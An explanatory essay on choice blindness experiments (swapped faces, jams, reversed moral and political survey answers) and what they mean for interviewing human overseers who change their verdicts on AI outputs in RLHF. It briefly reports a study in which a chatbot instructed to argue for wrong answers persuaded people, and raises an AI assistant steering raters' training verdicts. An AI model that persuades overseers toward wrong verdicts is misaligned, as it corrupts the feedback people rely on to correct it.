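# Choice blindness and the reasons judges give for changed verdicts

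## What does an interview about a changed verdict try to find out?

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that a choice or answer presented to her as her own is not the one she gave. Psychologists produce it by secretly replacing a person's answer with a different one, and many people in their experiments then sincerely explain a choice they never made. The experiments contribute to a long-running dispute in psychology and philosophy about how much people know about the causes of their own judgments.

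That dispute now matters for how people supervise artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models to behave as people want, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. An overseer is anyone whose verdicts on an AI system's outputs are used to train, correct or approve it. Overseers sometimes change their verdict on a case, and the easiest way to find out why is to ask them.

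In an invented case, Ruth checks the answers of a chatbot that gives health information. In March she rejects an answer that tells a user the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, because her guideline forbids "personal medical advice". In April she starts working with an AI assistant that summarises each case and argues for a verdict. In September she sees the identical answer again and accepts it. When an interviewer asks why, she says that she now understands the guideline better, and that the dose is general information rather than personal advice because it is printed on every packet.

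She may be quite right. But several different histories could have ended in that sentence.

The assistant may have persuaded Ruth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with a known right answer. The participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue for one side. When nobody told them afterwards which answer was right, a chatbot that had argued only for wrong answers in the earlier conversations still persuaded them 48% of the time. With feedback after every conversation, the figure was 21%. Ruth gets no such feedback, because nobody has an answer key for her guideline. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which is closer to her daily work, raters checked sentences for factual accuracy. Those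 who saw an assistant's judgment together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong.

She may also have learned from six months of cases to draw the line where the people who wrote the guideline intended. Or the rule may have changed. Perhaps a memo in June told the team to allow package-leaflet information, and she now follows it but has forgotten reading it. The order of the cases could matter too, since an answer about painkillers looks worse after a run of harmless recipes than after a run of bomb recipes. And a tired overseer at the end of a shift may allow an answer she would have stopped at nine in the morning.

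The verdict may also have changed for no particular reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Even where they had first called one response "much better", they chose it again only 74% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They chose that example because the scores diverged, so it shows how much ratings can vary but is little evidence of how often they do. They also grant that many judgments are stable, especially where one answer is clearly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two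 responses were on a five-point scale. When they met the same pairs again in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Judging similarity leaves less room for taste than stating a preference, and Ruth's task, applying a written rule, probably lies somewhere between. Still, if people change about a third of their preferences within three days, one reversal in six months hardly needs a special cause.

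These histories can overlap. The assistant may have persuaded Ruth by pointing to a sentence in the guideline that she had never read properly, in which case she learned something from the assistant's argument.

### Four questions that sound like one

"Why did you change your mind?" runs together at least four things an interviewer might want to know:

1. Did the verdict change?
2. What supports the present verdict?
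3. What caused the change?
4. What would Ruth have said in September without the assistant?

The log is the place to check whether a verdict changed. A changed verdict is a different judgment by the same person on the same or an equivalent case at a later time, so somebody has to check that the answer and the guideline were the same. Ruth's memory is a poor substitute for the log. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021), two philosophers writing on choice blindness, distinguish being wrong about what one's choice is from being right about it but not realising that it has changed. They think the second description fits the experiments better. If so, an overseer can report her current view accurately without knowing that she once held the opposite one.

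Ruth is an excellent source on what supports the present verdict. She can say how she reads "personal", and the interviewer can compare her reading with the text. Her reading would be hard to discover without talking to her. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their reading so consistently that a consistency test would not detect the difference. Among other remedies, they suggest interviews about how people understand the criteria.

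An interview about a changed verdict can try to find out what caused the change, or what the verdict would have been without the assistant. These questions usually have the same answer, but the answers can differ. Suppose the assistant's argument won Ruth over in July, and a memo arrived in August that would have won her over anyway. The argument caused the change, but she would have accepted the answer in September even without the assistant. An interviewer who wants to know how Ruth came to her view needs to ask what caused the change, while one who wants to know whether the assistant is steering the verdicts that go into training needs to ask what she would have decided without it.

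### Reasons and causes

Ruth's sentence about the packet gives a reason, and it may be a good one, but it may not be why she changed her verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In another example from the same entry, someone has two reasons to vacuum the house early: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She acts on only one of them, but could cite either without lying about what she believes. Similarly, Ruth could have the packet argument in mind, and be right about it, and still have accepted the answer because the assistant recommended it.

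Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, imagines a Professor Moody who believes that he grades essays purely on merit, though his moods sway him. A reference to Julio Iglesias that strikes him as pedestrian in one mood might have struck him as imaginative in another. Sandis denies that the mood is Moody's "real reason" for his judgment. Moody acted on considerations about the essay and reports them correctly, but he doesn't know why they seemed so weighty that day. On this view, psychologists who ask people for their reasons and then mark them wrong for leaving out a cause have confused asking for reasons with asking for causes. The people they tested may have understood the difference better than they did.

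Ruth's answer and the sentence "the assistant changed her verdict" can therefore both be true. She weighed the packet argument, and the assistant is the reason she gave it so much weight. This means she was not wrong about her own reasons, and it should make an interviewer more careful about which question to ask. But it doesn't show that she could have named the assistant's influence.

### Confabulation, lying, rationalisation and honest error

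Confabulation is a sincere explanation that a person gives without access to the real cause. According to Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, the person must be ignorant of key causes of her attitude or choice and must make a claim about those causes that her evidence does not support. A confabulated explanation can be true by luck, though most are not.

Bortolotti's discussion centres on a well-known experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but explained their choices by citing qualities such as softness or colour. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all say that their pair was the brightest. Sylvia chose hers because she believed it was the brightest, so she reports her reason correctly even though the belief is false. Roberto chose his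 because of its position and thought of brightness only when asked, so he confabulates. Swati also chose by position, but she takes "why" as a request for a justification and doesn't try to report a cause.

Ruth's case could be any of the three. If the guideline does forbid stating doses, and she accepted the answer because she misread the guideline, she made an honest error like Sylvia's and her account of herself is accurate. If tiredness or the assistant influenced her without her knowing, she is confabulating. If she thinks the interviewer is asking her to defend the verdict, she gives a defence, as Swati does. Bortolotti warns against acquitting Sylvia too quickly, because the position of the stockings may itself have caused her belief about their brightness. Sylvia may then know which belief she acted on but not what caused it. The same goes for Moody, and for Ruth if she did act on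 her reading of the guideline but got that reading from the assistant.

Lying is easier to distinguish from confabulation than rationalisation is. If Ruth remembers clicking "accept" without reading, and talks about the guideline to hide it, she knows that her story is untrue. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, describes rationalisation as motivated self-justification, whereas confabulation fills a gap in self-explanation. In her example, someone walks past a beggar in the rain, then sees a friend give money and decides that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. The walker has access to the true explanation, that it was cold and the wallet was hard to reach, but would rather have a nicer one. If the walker mentions drugs only to defend not giving, that is rationalisation alone. If the walker also sincerely believes that this was the reason, the walker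 is confabulating as well. Jefferson thinks the two often coincide.

Ruth might give a reason rather than say she doesn't know because, according to Bortolotti, people who confabulate are unaware that they don't know. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling proposes that they confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by the reasons that moved them. Contrary to the usual interpretation, Keeling takes the cases to support the idea that people have distinctive access to why they hold their attitudes. *Neo-Ryleanism about self-understanding* (2024) questions whether the experiments demonstrate widespread confabulation. It would therefore be premature to presume that Ruth is confabulating, but checking her sincerity would not settle the matter, because it can detect only lying.

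### The verdict that nobody observes

The counterfactual question has an exact form. Write Y(1) for Ruth's September verdict with the assistant's influence and Y(0) for her September verdict without it, and count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The causal effect of the assistant on Ruth's verdict is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Ruth worked with the assistant and accepted the answer, so Y(1) = 1. If she would have rejected it without the assistant, Y(0) = 0 and the effect is 1. If she would have accepted it anyway, the effect is 0. Nobody can observe how she would have judged the case that September without those months of help. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the inability to observe both values for the same person the fundamental problem of causal inference. He also insists that an effect is always relative to an alternative. "Without the assistant" might mean that Ruth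 works alone or with a colleague who argues just as hard, and Y(0) could differ between the two.

Ruth's March verdict can stand in for the missing value, her verdict without the assistant, only under two assumptions that Holland spells out. Her verdict without the assistant must not depend on when she gives it, and having judged the case once must not affect how she judges it later. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, but Ruth has had six months of experience and perhaps a memo, and she may remember the case. Holland also remarks that if a light had been flickering on and off for no apparent reason, he would doubt that he could learn anything from flicking the switch. The same doubt applies to an overseer whose verdicts vary from week to week for no apparent reason.

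An experiment avoids the problem by estimating an average effect instead. Researchers give the assistant to a random half of a large group of overseers and compare the two halves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% accept the painkiller answer without the assistant and 55% accept it with the assistant, an average effect of 15 percentage points. The assistant may have turned 15 overseers in every 100 from rejection to acceptance and changed no other verdicts, or it may have turned 25 towards acceptance and 10 towards rejection. Ruth is one of the 55 in every 100 who accept with the assistant. The share of them who would have rejected the answer without it is 15 in 55 (27%) in the first case and 25 in 55 (45%) in the second, though the average effect is the same. Holland writes that the average may be irrelevant for a single person, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

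### What makes a report reliable evidence

So the experiment does not make the interview redundant, because Ruth might know something about herself that the average doesn't show. For her report to be reliable evidence for a cause, she only has to be more likely to give it when that cause was at work than when it was not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she is to give it, and it can be calculated once there are figures for the two probabilities.

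"I understand the guideline better now" may be weak evidence of learning by this test. An overseer who had learned would say it, but so might one whom the assistant had talked into changing her verdict, or one who was just tired in September and found a decent argument for her verdict afterwards. "In July the assistant showed me the exemption in section four, which I had never read" seems stronger, since fewer people would say it if nothing of the kind had happened. The test doesn't depend on whether she is sincere or how good her reason is.

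The test also does not require introspective access, meaning first-person knowledge of one's own mental processes that an informed observer could not get by watching. Ruth may name the assistant as the influence only because she supposes that assistants persuade people. A colleague with the log could suppose the same, and if his guesses are as accurate as her reports, asking her adds nothing to the log. Finding out whether her reports are more accurate requires cases in which an experimenter controls the influence, so that the reports can be compared with a known cause.

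## What happens when people are asked to explain a choice they did not make?

In a choice blindness experiment, the experimenter knows what a participant chose, though not why. When she explains the opposite choice, she cannot be reporting why she made it, because she didn't make that choice.

### The card trick

The experiment that gave the effect its name used photographs of faces. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. After six of the pairs, the experimenter asked for their reasons. In three of those six, he had swapped the faces.

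A magician had coached the research team. On a manipulated trial, the experimenter showed the participant photographs of two women, with a card hidden behind each photograph that showed the other woman's face. After the participant pointed to the one she preferred, he laid the photographs down and slid the hidden card across the table to her, covering the photograph she had chosen with his sleeve. About two seconds passed before she picked up the card. She then explained why she had preferred the woman on it, although she had chosen the other one.

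The team varied viewing time and how alike the paired faces were, either of which might affect whether people noticed the swap. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others took as long as they liked. Independent judges gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and the other set 3.4.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw at once how the trick worked because the experimenter had fumbled it, which left 354 manipulated trials. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) as they happened. An interviewer then asked them increasingly pointed questions, starting with what they had thought of the experiment, and finally described the trick in full. Participants who now said they had noticed something like it could go through their pictures and pick out the ones they suspected. The researchers counted a swap as noticed if the participant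 picked the right picture, even if she also picked some wrong ones. By this generous count, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. If the interviewer had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, he would have recorded only one late detection.

People given five seconds to look at the faces noticed no more swaps than people given two, but those who could look for as long as they liked noticed more. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people caught at most 27% of the swaps as they happened. Across the whole experiment, they were no better at catching swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. Inattention to the pictures doesn't seem to explain the missed swaps. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, eye tracking showed that participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing.

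The 26% detection rate overstates how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because anyone who catches one starts watching for the next. In another computer version, with five swaps in 30 trials, participants noticed 32% of the swaps. When the researchers excluded every trial after a participant's first detection, the figure fell to 20%.

Many more people believed they would notice a switch than actually did. The interviewer described the experiment as hypothetical to participants who had shown no sign of suspicion and asked whether they would notice such a switch. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% thought they would. However, some participants who stayed silent may have noticed the switches, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil measurements as evidence of covert detection.

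### Reasons for the wrong face

For an interviewer, what the participants said matters more than how many of them noticed the swap. Johansson and colleagues transcribed the explanations and compared those that followed a swap with those that followed an ordinary trial. Common sense suggests that someone explaining a choice she didn't make would more often be lost for words, giggle, or talk about what she had thought earlier instead of the picture in front of her. The team turned these expectations into eight measures. They measured length by computer, and raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged the rest.

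| Feature of the explanation | Expected after a swap | Found after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| No reason at all ("I don't know") | More often | No difference |
| Length | Shorter | No difference (38 characters on average, against 33) |
| Laughter | More | No difference |
| Past tense | More | No difference |
| Emotional engagement | Less | No difference |
| Detail | Less | No difference |
| Certainty | Less | No difference |
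| Questioning one's own choice or motives | More | More, but in only 5% of explanations |

On scales from 1 to 5, the average scores were 3.5 for emotion, 3.1 for detail and 3.3 for certainty, so the explanations given after a swap had plenty of room to score lower. This makes it unlikely that a difference was hidden because bored participants gave flat explanations throughout.

A better reason for caution is that the participants said so little. An explanation of 33 or 38 characters is about as long as "She looks kind and has lovely eyes". Raters can hardly find subtle signs of invention in so short a remark, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that real and invented explanations are the same. A half-hour interview would give an interviewer more material, though the experiment doesn't show that this would help.

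The researchers also compared the explanations with the two faces. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the face in the participant's hand had. In the paper's illustration, a person who had chosen a blonde woman gives dark hair as her reason. Dark hair could not have been why she chose the blonde woman, so if she was sincere, this is confabulation beyond reasonable doubt.

Other explanations fitted only the face that the participant had originally chosen. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say they chose her for her smile. The woman they had actually chosen was smiling, so they were reporting something true about their original choice without noticing that it didn't match the picture in their hand. The experiment therefore recorded truthful reports as well as confabulations. The researchers counted an explanation as either one only if all the raters agreed.

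Many explanations fell between these extremes. "She has a nice face" could be about anybody. Johansson and colleagues think such a remark is probably a confabulation when it follows a swap, since the participant is looking at a face she rejected, but the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

The same check cannot work on an ordinary trial, where the participant is holding the face she chose. If she mentions its dark hair, the face does have dark hair, whether or not that influenced her choice. The trick can expose a false explanation only by creating a mismatch between the face she chose and the face she is handed, and most explanations in everyday life involve no such mismatch.

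### Jam, tea and the objection that faces are special

The card trick might reveal something about faces and little about choices in general, because people may take in a face as a whole and find it hard to put into words. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore moved to a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. They built jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so that each jar held both varieties being compared. Each of 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and the experimenters manipulated one of the two comparisons. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, the other closed each jar and turned it upside down. The shopper then named her favourite, but when she tried it again and explained her choice, she was sampling the variety she had rejected.

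Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately, for both jam and tea, and claimed at the end to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In about 12% more, they described the second sample as stronger or sweeter, for example, without realising that it was a different product. These three responses together accounted for about a third of the swaps, and for less than half even with the most dissimilar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

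The shoppers said the samples were easy to tell apart, rating the ease at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Their confidence in their choice averaged 8.0 for both. Neither rating was significantly lower after an unnoticed swap, although the difference in ease for tea came close to significance. The researchers had promised half of the shoppers the jar or packet they chose as a present, expecting this to make them pay more attention. The promise made no difference to how often shoppers noticed a jam swap, and with tea these shoppers noticed only 19.6% of the swaps, compared with 46.3% among the rest. Hall and colleagues suggest that the present may have made people less critical, but they think it more likely that some shoppers who were not promised one claimed to have noticed swaps they had missed.

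### Arguing for the opposite moral view

People expect to be able to defend their moral opinions, though few feel obliged to have reasons for liking a face or a jam, so moral opinions are closer to Ruth's work of judging an answer against a guideline. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. They rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), with 5 as neutral. One group of 81 rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, including government surveillance of email, the purchase of sex where it is legal, and the sheltering of immigrants whom the state had ordered to leave.

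Before the survey, the researchers lightly glued a slip of paper with the original statements over reversed versions of them on the first page. When a participant finished that page and folded it over the back of the clipboard, a patch of stronger glue there pulled the slip off. She filled in the second page and then turned back to the first, where the reversed statements now appeared beside her own ratings.

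Suppose a participant had given a 9 to the statement that large-scale surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a way of fighting crime and terrorism. Her handwritten 9 was still there, but "forbidden" had been replaced with "permitted", so her answer now meant that she completely supported surveillance instead of completely opposing it.

The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed. After each statement he summed up her position in a question of the form "so you do agree that...?", to make sure she understood what her rating now implied. This removed any doubt about the wording, but it also meant that another person was telling her what she thought.

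The researchers discarded the roughly 10% of trials with neutral ratings, which a reversal does not change, and 13 trials in which the trick had failed. Participants noticed 33.8% of the reversals on general principles at the time and said afterwards that they had noticed another 10.6%. On current issues, the figures were 48.6% and 1.4%. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly lower one for late detection on principles.) Hardly anyone suspected a trick. Those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and most of them corrected the rating.

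Participants accepted roughly half of the reversals, but because most of them faced two, 69% of participants accepted at least one. The 69% figure shouldn't be read as the chance that a person will miss any given reversal.

People missed reversals of strong opinions as well as mild ones. An unnoticed reversal moved the participant's position by 4.4 points on average, about half the length of the scale. People noticed more often when they felt strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals from one end of the scale to the other (1 to 9 or 9 to 1). Hall and colleagues point out that strength of opinion and size of the change went together in their design. A reversal turns a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4, so people with strong opinions may have noticed more often because the change was bigger.

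People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more or less likely to correct a reversal than others. Politically active people seemed more likely to correct one on the current issues. Someone who has argued about surveillance before is presumably more likely to notice that her answer has been reversed, but the experiment does not separate practice in arguing from interest in the subject.

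### Could a stranger hear the original opinion?

A participant might accept the reversed statement out of politeness, then slip back into defending her real view when asked to explain it. To check for this, Hall and colleagues gave three raters transcripts of the explanations, with the experimenter's words and any direct mention of which way the rating went removed. The raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, used the same 9-point scale to estimate how strongly each speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement.

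The raters largely agreed with one another. The correlation between their estimates was 0.70 for ordinary answers and 0.77 for accepted reversals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They could also infer the participants' positions from the arguments. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the participants' own ratings for ordinary answers, and at 0.71 with the positions assigned by the trick for accepted reversals. The more extreme the assigned position was, the more strongly people tended to argue for it.

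The researchers then counted an explanation as support for the opposite view only if all three raters heard it that way. By this standard, 53% of the participants argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once. This is lower than the 69% who accepted a reversal because some of them gave explanations that divided the raters or moved back towards their original view.

These explanations are harder to dismiss as short, empty remarks than the ones people gave for choosing faces, because a stranger could tell from them which side the speaker was on and roughly how firmly. They are also harder to classify as confabulation. A woman who says she picked a photograph for its dark hair is making a false claim about the past, but a man who says surveillance is acceptable because it catches terrorists may, like the shopper Swati, be justifying the view rather than explaining what led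 him to it.

Hall and his co-authors argue against two ways of dismissing their result. One is to say that people who will defend the opposite view moments later had no real opinion, but then about half the population would have no opinions on some of the most prominent issues in Swedish public debate. The other is to blame the scale for failing to capture what people thought, but that would discredit many surveys that rely on similar scales and much smaller differences. Hall took a kinder view of the participants when he told Scientific American that the result showed "how open and flexible people can actually be". That flexibility would be welcome if they had weighed a new argument, but nobody offered them one, and they supplied the arguments themselves.

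### Voters and believers

Political opinions might be firmer, especially during an election, when parties and newspapers repeat the arguments every day. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) questioned people on the streets of Malmö and Lund towards the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They asked people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes or lower income taxes. People marked their answers on a line from 0 to 100%.

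Of the 160 people in the final sample, 47 were in a control group whose answers the experimenter did not change. With the other 113, he watched the participant fill in the form and secretly completed a second one that favoured the other side. He hid this second form, with glue on its back, under his notebook. When the participant returned the original, the experimenter put the notebook down on it, and the false answers stuck over the real ones. A participant who had wanted higher petrol taxes, for example, then had to explain why she wanted lower ones.

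The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked each person to explain about four of them. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of people corrected none. As in the park, those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the line, and only one person suspected the experimenter. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no more likely to correct an answer.

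The experimenter then laid a coloured transparent sheet over the form and, with the participant, counted how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants, the total now favoured the side opposite to their voting intention or, if they had been undecided, opposite to their real answers. All of them accepted the total as their own. This is less surprising than it looks, because anyone who had not corrected the individual answers had little reason to dispute their sum. Many also moved their voting intention towards the false total.

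Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, they altered people's answers to political statements, both in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions. People were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. The shoppers in Lund had shown no such drop. Confidence may therefore help indicate whether an opinion is the speaker's own, at least in politics, but an interviewer would need to know how confident that person normally sounds.

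Religious belief is a harder test still, since it is part of many people's identity. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial portion of participants endorsed the reversed answers and justified them. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the manipulation. Afterwards, participants' religious attitudes moved toward the false answers by more than one standard deviation, which psychologists consider a large effect.

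### What a fluent reason proves

In these experiments, some people sincerely gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made, so a reason's fluency and sincerity do not show that it is true. This conclusion does not depend on how many people missed the swaps, because one case is enough to establish it, such as a person who sincerely praises the dark hair of a woman she rejected in favour of a blonde.

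Manipulated and ordinary trials can be compared using a likelihood ratio, which relates how often a feature appears in explanations of real choices to how often it appears in explanations given after an unnoticed swap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 in 100 explanations sound confident in both cases. The ratio is 1, so hearing a confident explanation doesn't help a listener tell whether the speaker made the choice. In the face experiment, the ratio seems to have been near 1 for length, detail, emotion and certainty. Questioning one's own motives was a better sign of a swap, but 95% of the explanations that followed a swap didn't include it.

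People can give convincing reasons for choices they did not make, but this does not show that the reasons they give for their real choices are false. A student can write a good essay about a novel she hasn't read, yet most students who write good essays may have read the book. A teacher could not find out how many had by collecting good essays from students who hadn't. Similarly, researchers cannot learn how often people explain their real choices correctly by studying only their explanations of choices they did not make.

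Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which confabulation would be normal and truthful explanation would need proof. The argument is that if nobody can tell explanations of real choices from explanations given after a swap, the same mental process may have produced both, and after a swap that process was invention. *Choice Blindness*, Johansson's doctoral thesis (2006), develops this idea using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people often interpret their own behaviour much as they would interpret somebody else's. Johansson describes his participants as reasoning, "They took the card, so they must have wanted it." He adds that it is hard to draw strong conclusions about the nature of beliefs and intentions from his experiments.

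Even if he is right that people work out their reasons by interpretation, their explanations of real choices could still be mostly true. A participant who knows that she generally likes dark hair might hold a photograph of a dark-haired woman, believe that she chose it, and infer that the hair was the reason. If she did choose that photograph, the inference may well be correct. It goes wrong after a swap because the experimenter has given her a false premise. The error rate after a swap is therefore no guide to the error rate without one.

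A friend who knew the participant's taste in hair could draw the same inference, so it doesn't require introspection. But the participant who praised a smile while holding a photo of a solemn face must have based her explanation at least partly on her original choice. This is evidence that she remembered what she chose, and possibly that she knew why she chose it, although the smile may just have been something she remembered about the face. Johansson and colleagues' experiment can't be used to tell which, because nobody knows what made her prefer that face.

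Ruth's situation is like an ordinary trial in these experiments, because nobody has tampered with her September verdict and she really did accept the painkiller answer. The experiments therefore give her interviewer no reason to think her explanation is false, but they do mean that how well she puts it is no reason to think it true. They also give him a reason to read the log carefully. If he opens it at the wrong line and asks Ruth why she rejected an answer she had accepted, she may give him a sensible and sincere account of a rejection that never took place.

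## When do people notice the switch, and does silence mean they were fooled?

Ruth might also notice the interviewer's mistake and say nothing. She may think it rude to correct him, or assume the log is right and she has forgotten. Her explanation would then mislead him as much as if she hadn't noticed. The experimenters who swapped faces and jam had a similar problem, because they counted a swap as missed when the participant gave no sign of noticing.

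Participants may have stayed silent out of politeness, or because they trusted the experimenter's record more than their own memory. They may not have been paying attention or cared much which option they got, or they may have forgotten what they chose. An interviewer needs to know the reason, because an overseer who stays silent out of politeness still knows her own verdict, unlike one who has forgotten it.

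### People who noticed and said nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether participants noticed swaps without mentioning them. On a computer, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher for beauty in a competition. After eight of the choices, the program displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and the participant then explained the choice. Nobody had told the participants to look out for mistakes. At the end, the researchers told participants that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to identify those pairs on a sheet showing all 30. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the original card trick had.

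| Sign of noticing | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Objected while explaining the choice | 56% of swaps | 60% of swaps |
| Picked out the swapped pair afterwards | 84% of swaps | 43% of swaps |
| Did at least one of these | 92% of swaps | 72% of swaps |
| Mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them | 30 of 34 people who answered | 11 of 20 people who answered |
| Claimed afterwards to have noticed | Everyone | Everyone who answered |

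The detection rate depends heavily on whether researchers count objections made at the time or swaps identified later. The first swap of photographs shows this most clearly, because participants had not yet had a chance to become suspicious. Of the 41 people, 10 (24%) objected to it at the time and 31 (76%) picked it out later.

Ten people never objected to any swap of photographs, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating. Others spoke up only after several swaps because they first thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault.

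The later identifications don't reliably show that participants noticed a swap when it happened. A participant who remembers explaining a picture of a beach, and now sees that she prefers the mountain beside it, can work out that the program swapped them even if she noticed nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have contributed. The sheet also missed many swaps that people had certainly noticed. In the face experiment, they failed to pick out 47% of the swaps they had objected to aloud.

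The researchers therefore also measured pupil size, since pupils widen when people are surprised. On average, participants' pupils were wider after a swap than on an ordinary trial, whether or not they objected. The crucial cases are the swaps that people neither objected to nor picked out later. In these cases, pupils widened with faces, but with photographs there were only 16 usable recordings and the difference could have been chance.

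Wider pupils don't necessarily mean that a person is aware of the swap. An earlier study by Pärnamets and colleagues also found them after swaps that participants had accepted, and attributed them to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that their participants could identify most of the swaps afterwards. This is a good reply for the photographs but a poor one for the faces, where people identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Pupil size is also an unreliable guide to individual trials. Using it alone, the researchers could tell a swap from an ordinary trial 66% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

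### Is it politeness?

If people stay silent to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, those less affected by social pressure should object more often. Remington, White and colleagues tested this in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024). They compared 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults, because earlier research had found autistic people less susceptible to such pressure. Participants chose between faces on a computer, which then showed them the wrong face on a fifth of trials. The two groups noticed the swaps at similar rates, were equally confident, and justified their choices in similar ways.

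The abstract's conclusion that social demands do not influence choice blindness is too strong. An experiment with 37 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and a computer-based task may give participants little reason to be polite. A summary from Remington and colleagues' research centre more carefully says only that choice blindness does not seem to be "a solely social phenomenon". Researchers have also given participants questionnaires about their wish to make a good impression and their readiness to comply. Some see no connection between the results and missed swaps, while Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed.

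Asking people to object is more informative, because it removes politeness as a reason for silence. Vogel's doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and then said which facial feature had mattered most. They could reject the face on the screen by pressing a button marked "I actually preferred the other face". Half knew nothing about the eight swaps and missed 58%. The other half were told that swaps would occur and instructed to catch them, but still missed 24%.

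Neither politeness nor playing along can explain that 24%, because the task was to object. These people had just chosen a face and were watching for the wrong one, yet they accepted it. Grassi and colleagues' results cast doubt on how many participants in the earlier experiments were sincere, but Vogel's make it hard to believe that none were. The difference of 34 percentage points between the groups shouldn't be attributed entirely to politeness, though, because the instruction may also have led people to study and memorise the face they chose.

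### Trust in the record

A participant who half-notices a swap has to decide whether she or the experimenter made a mistake. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tried to influence that decision in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, with swaps on trials 7, 10 and 14. They justified each choice by pressing one of seven buttons, one of which read "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, some students saw a fake Windows error. An actor posing as a researcher then came to fix it, and either acted very confident or admitted that he lacked the skills.

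Before the error, between 11% and 15% of each group reported the swap. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. The competent group had sat through the same interruption, so the interruption alone can't explain the increase. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

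In the second experiment, with 41 students, the actor sat in the waiting room, pretended to be another participant, and either praised or disparaged the laboratory. None of the students who heard praise reported the first swap, but 25% of those who heard criticism did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, changed only the welcome message, and participants again reported the first swap more often when the team sounded less competent. In both experiments the difference faded with later swaps.

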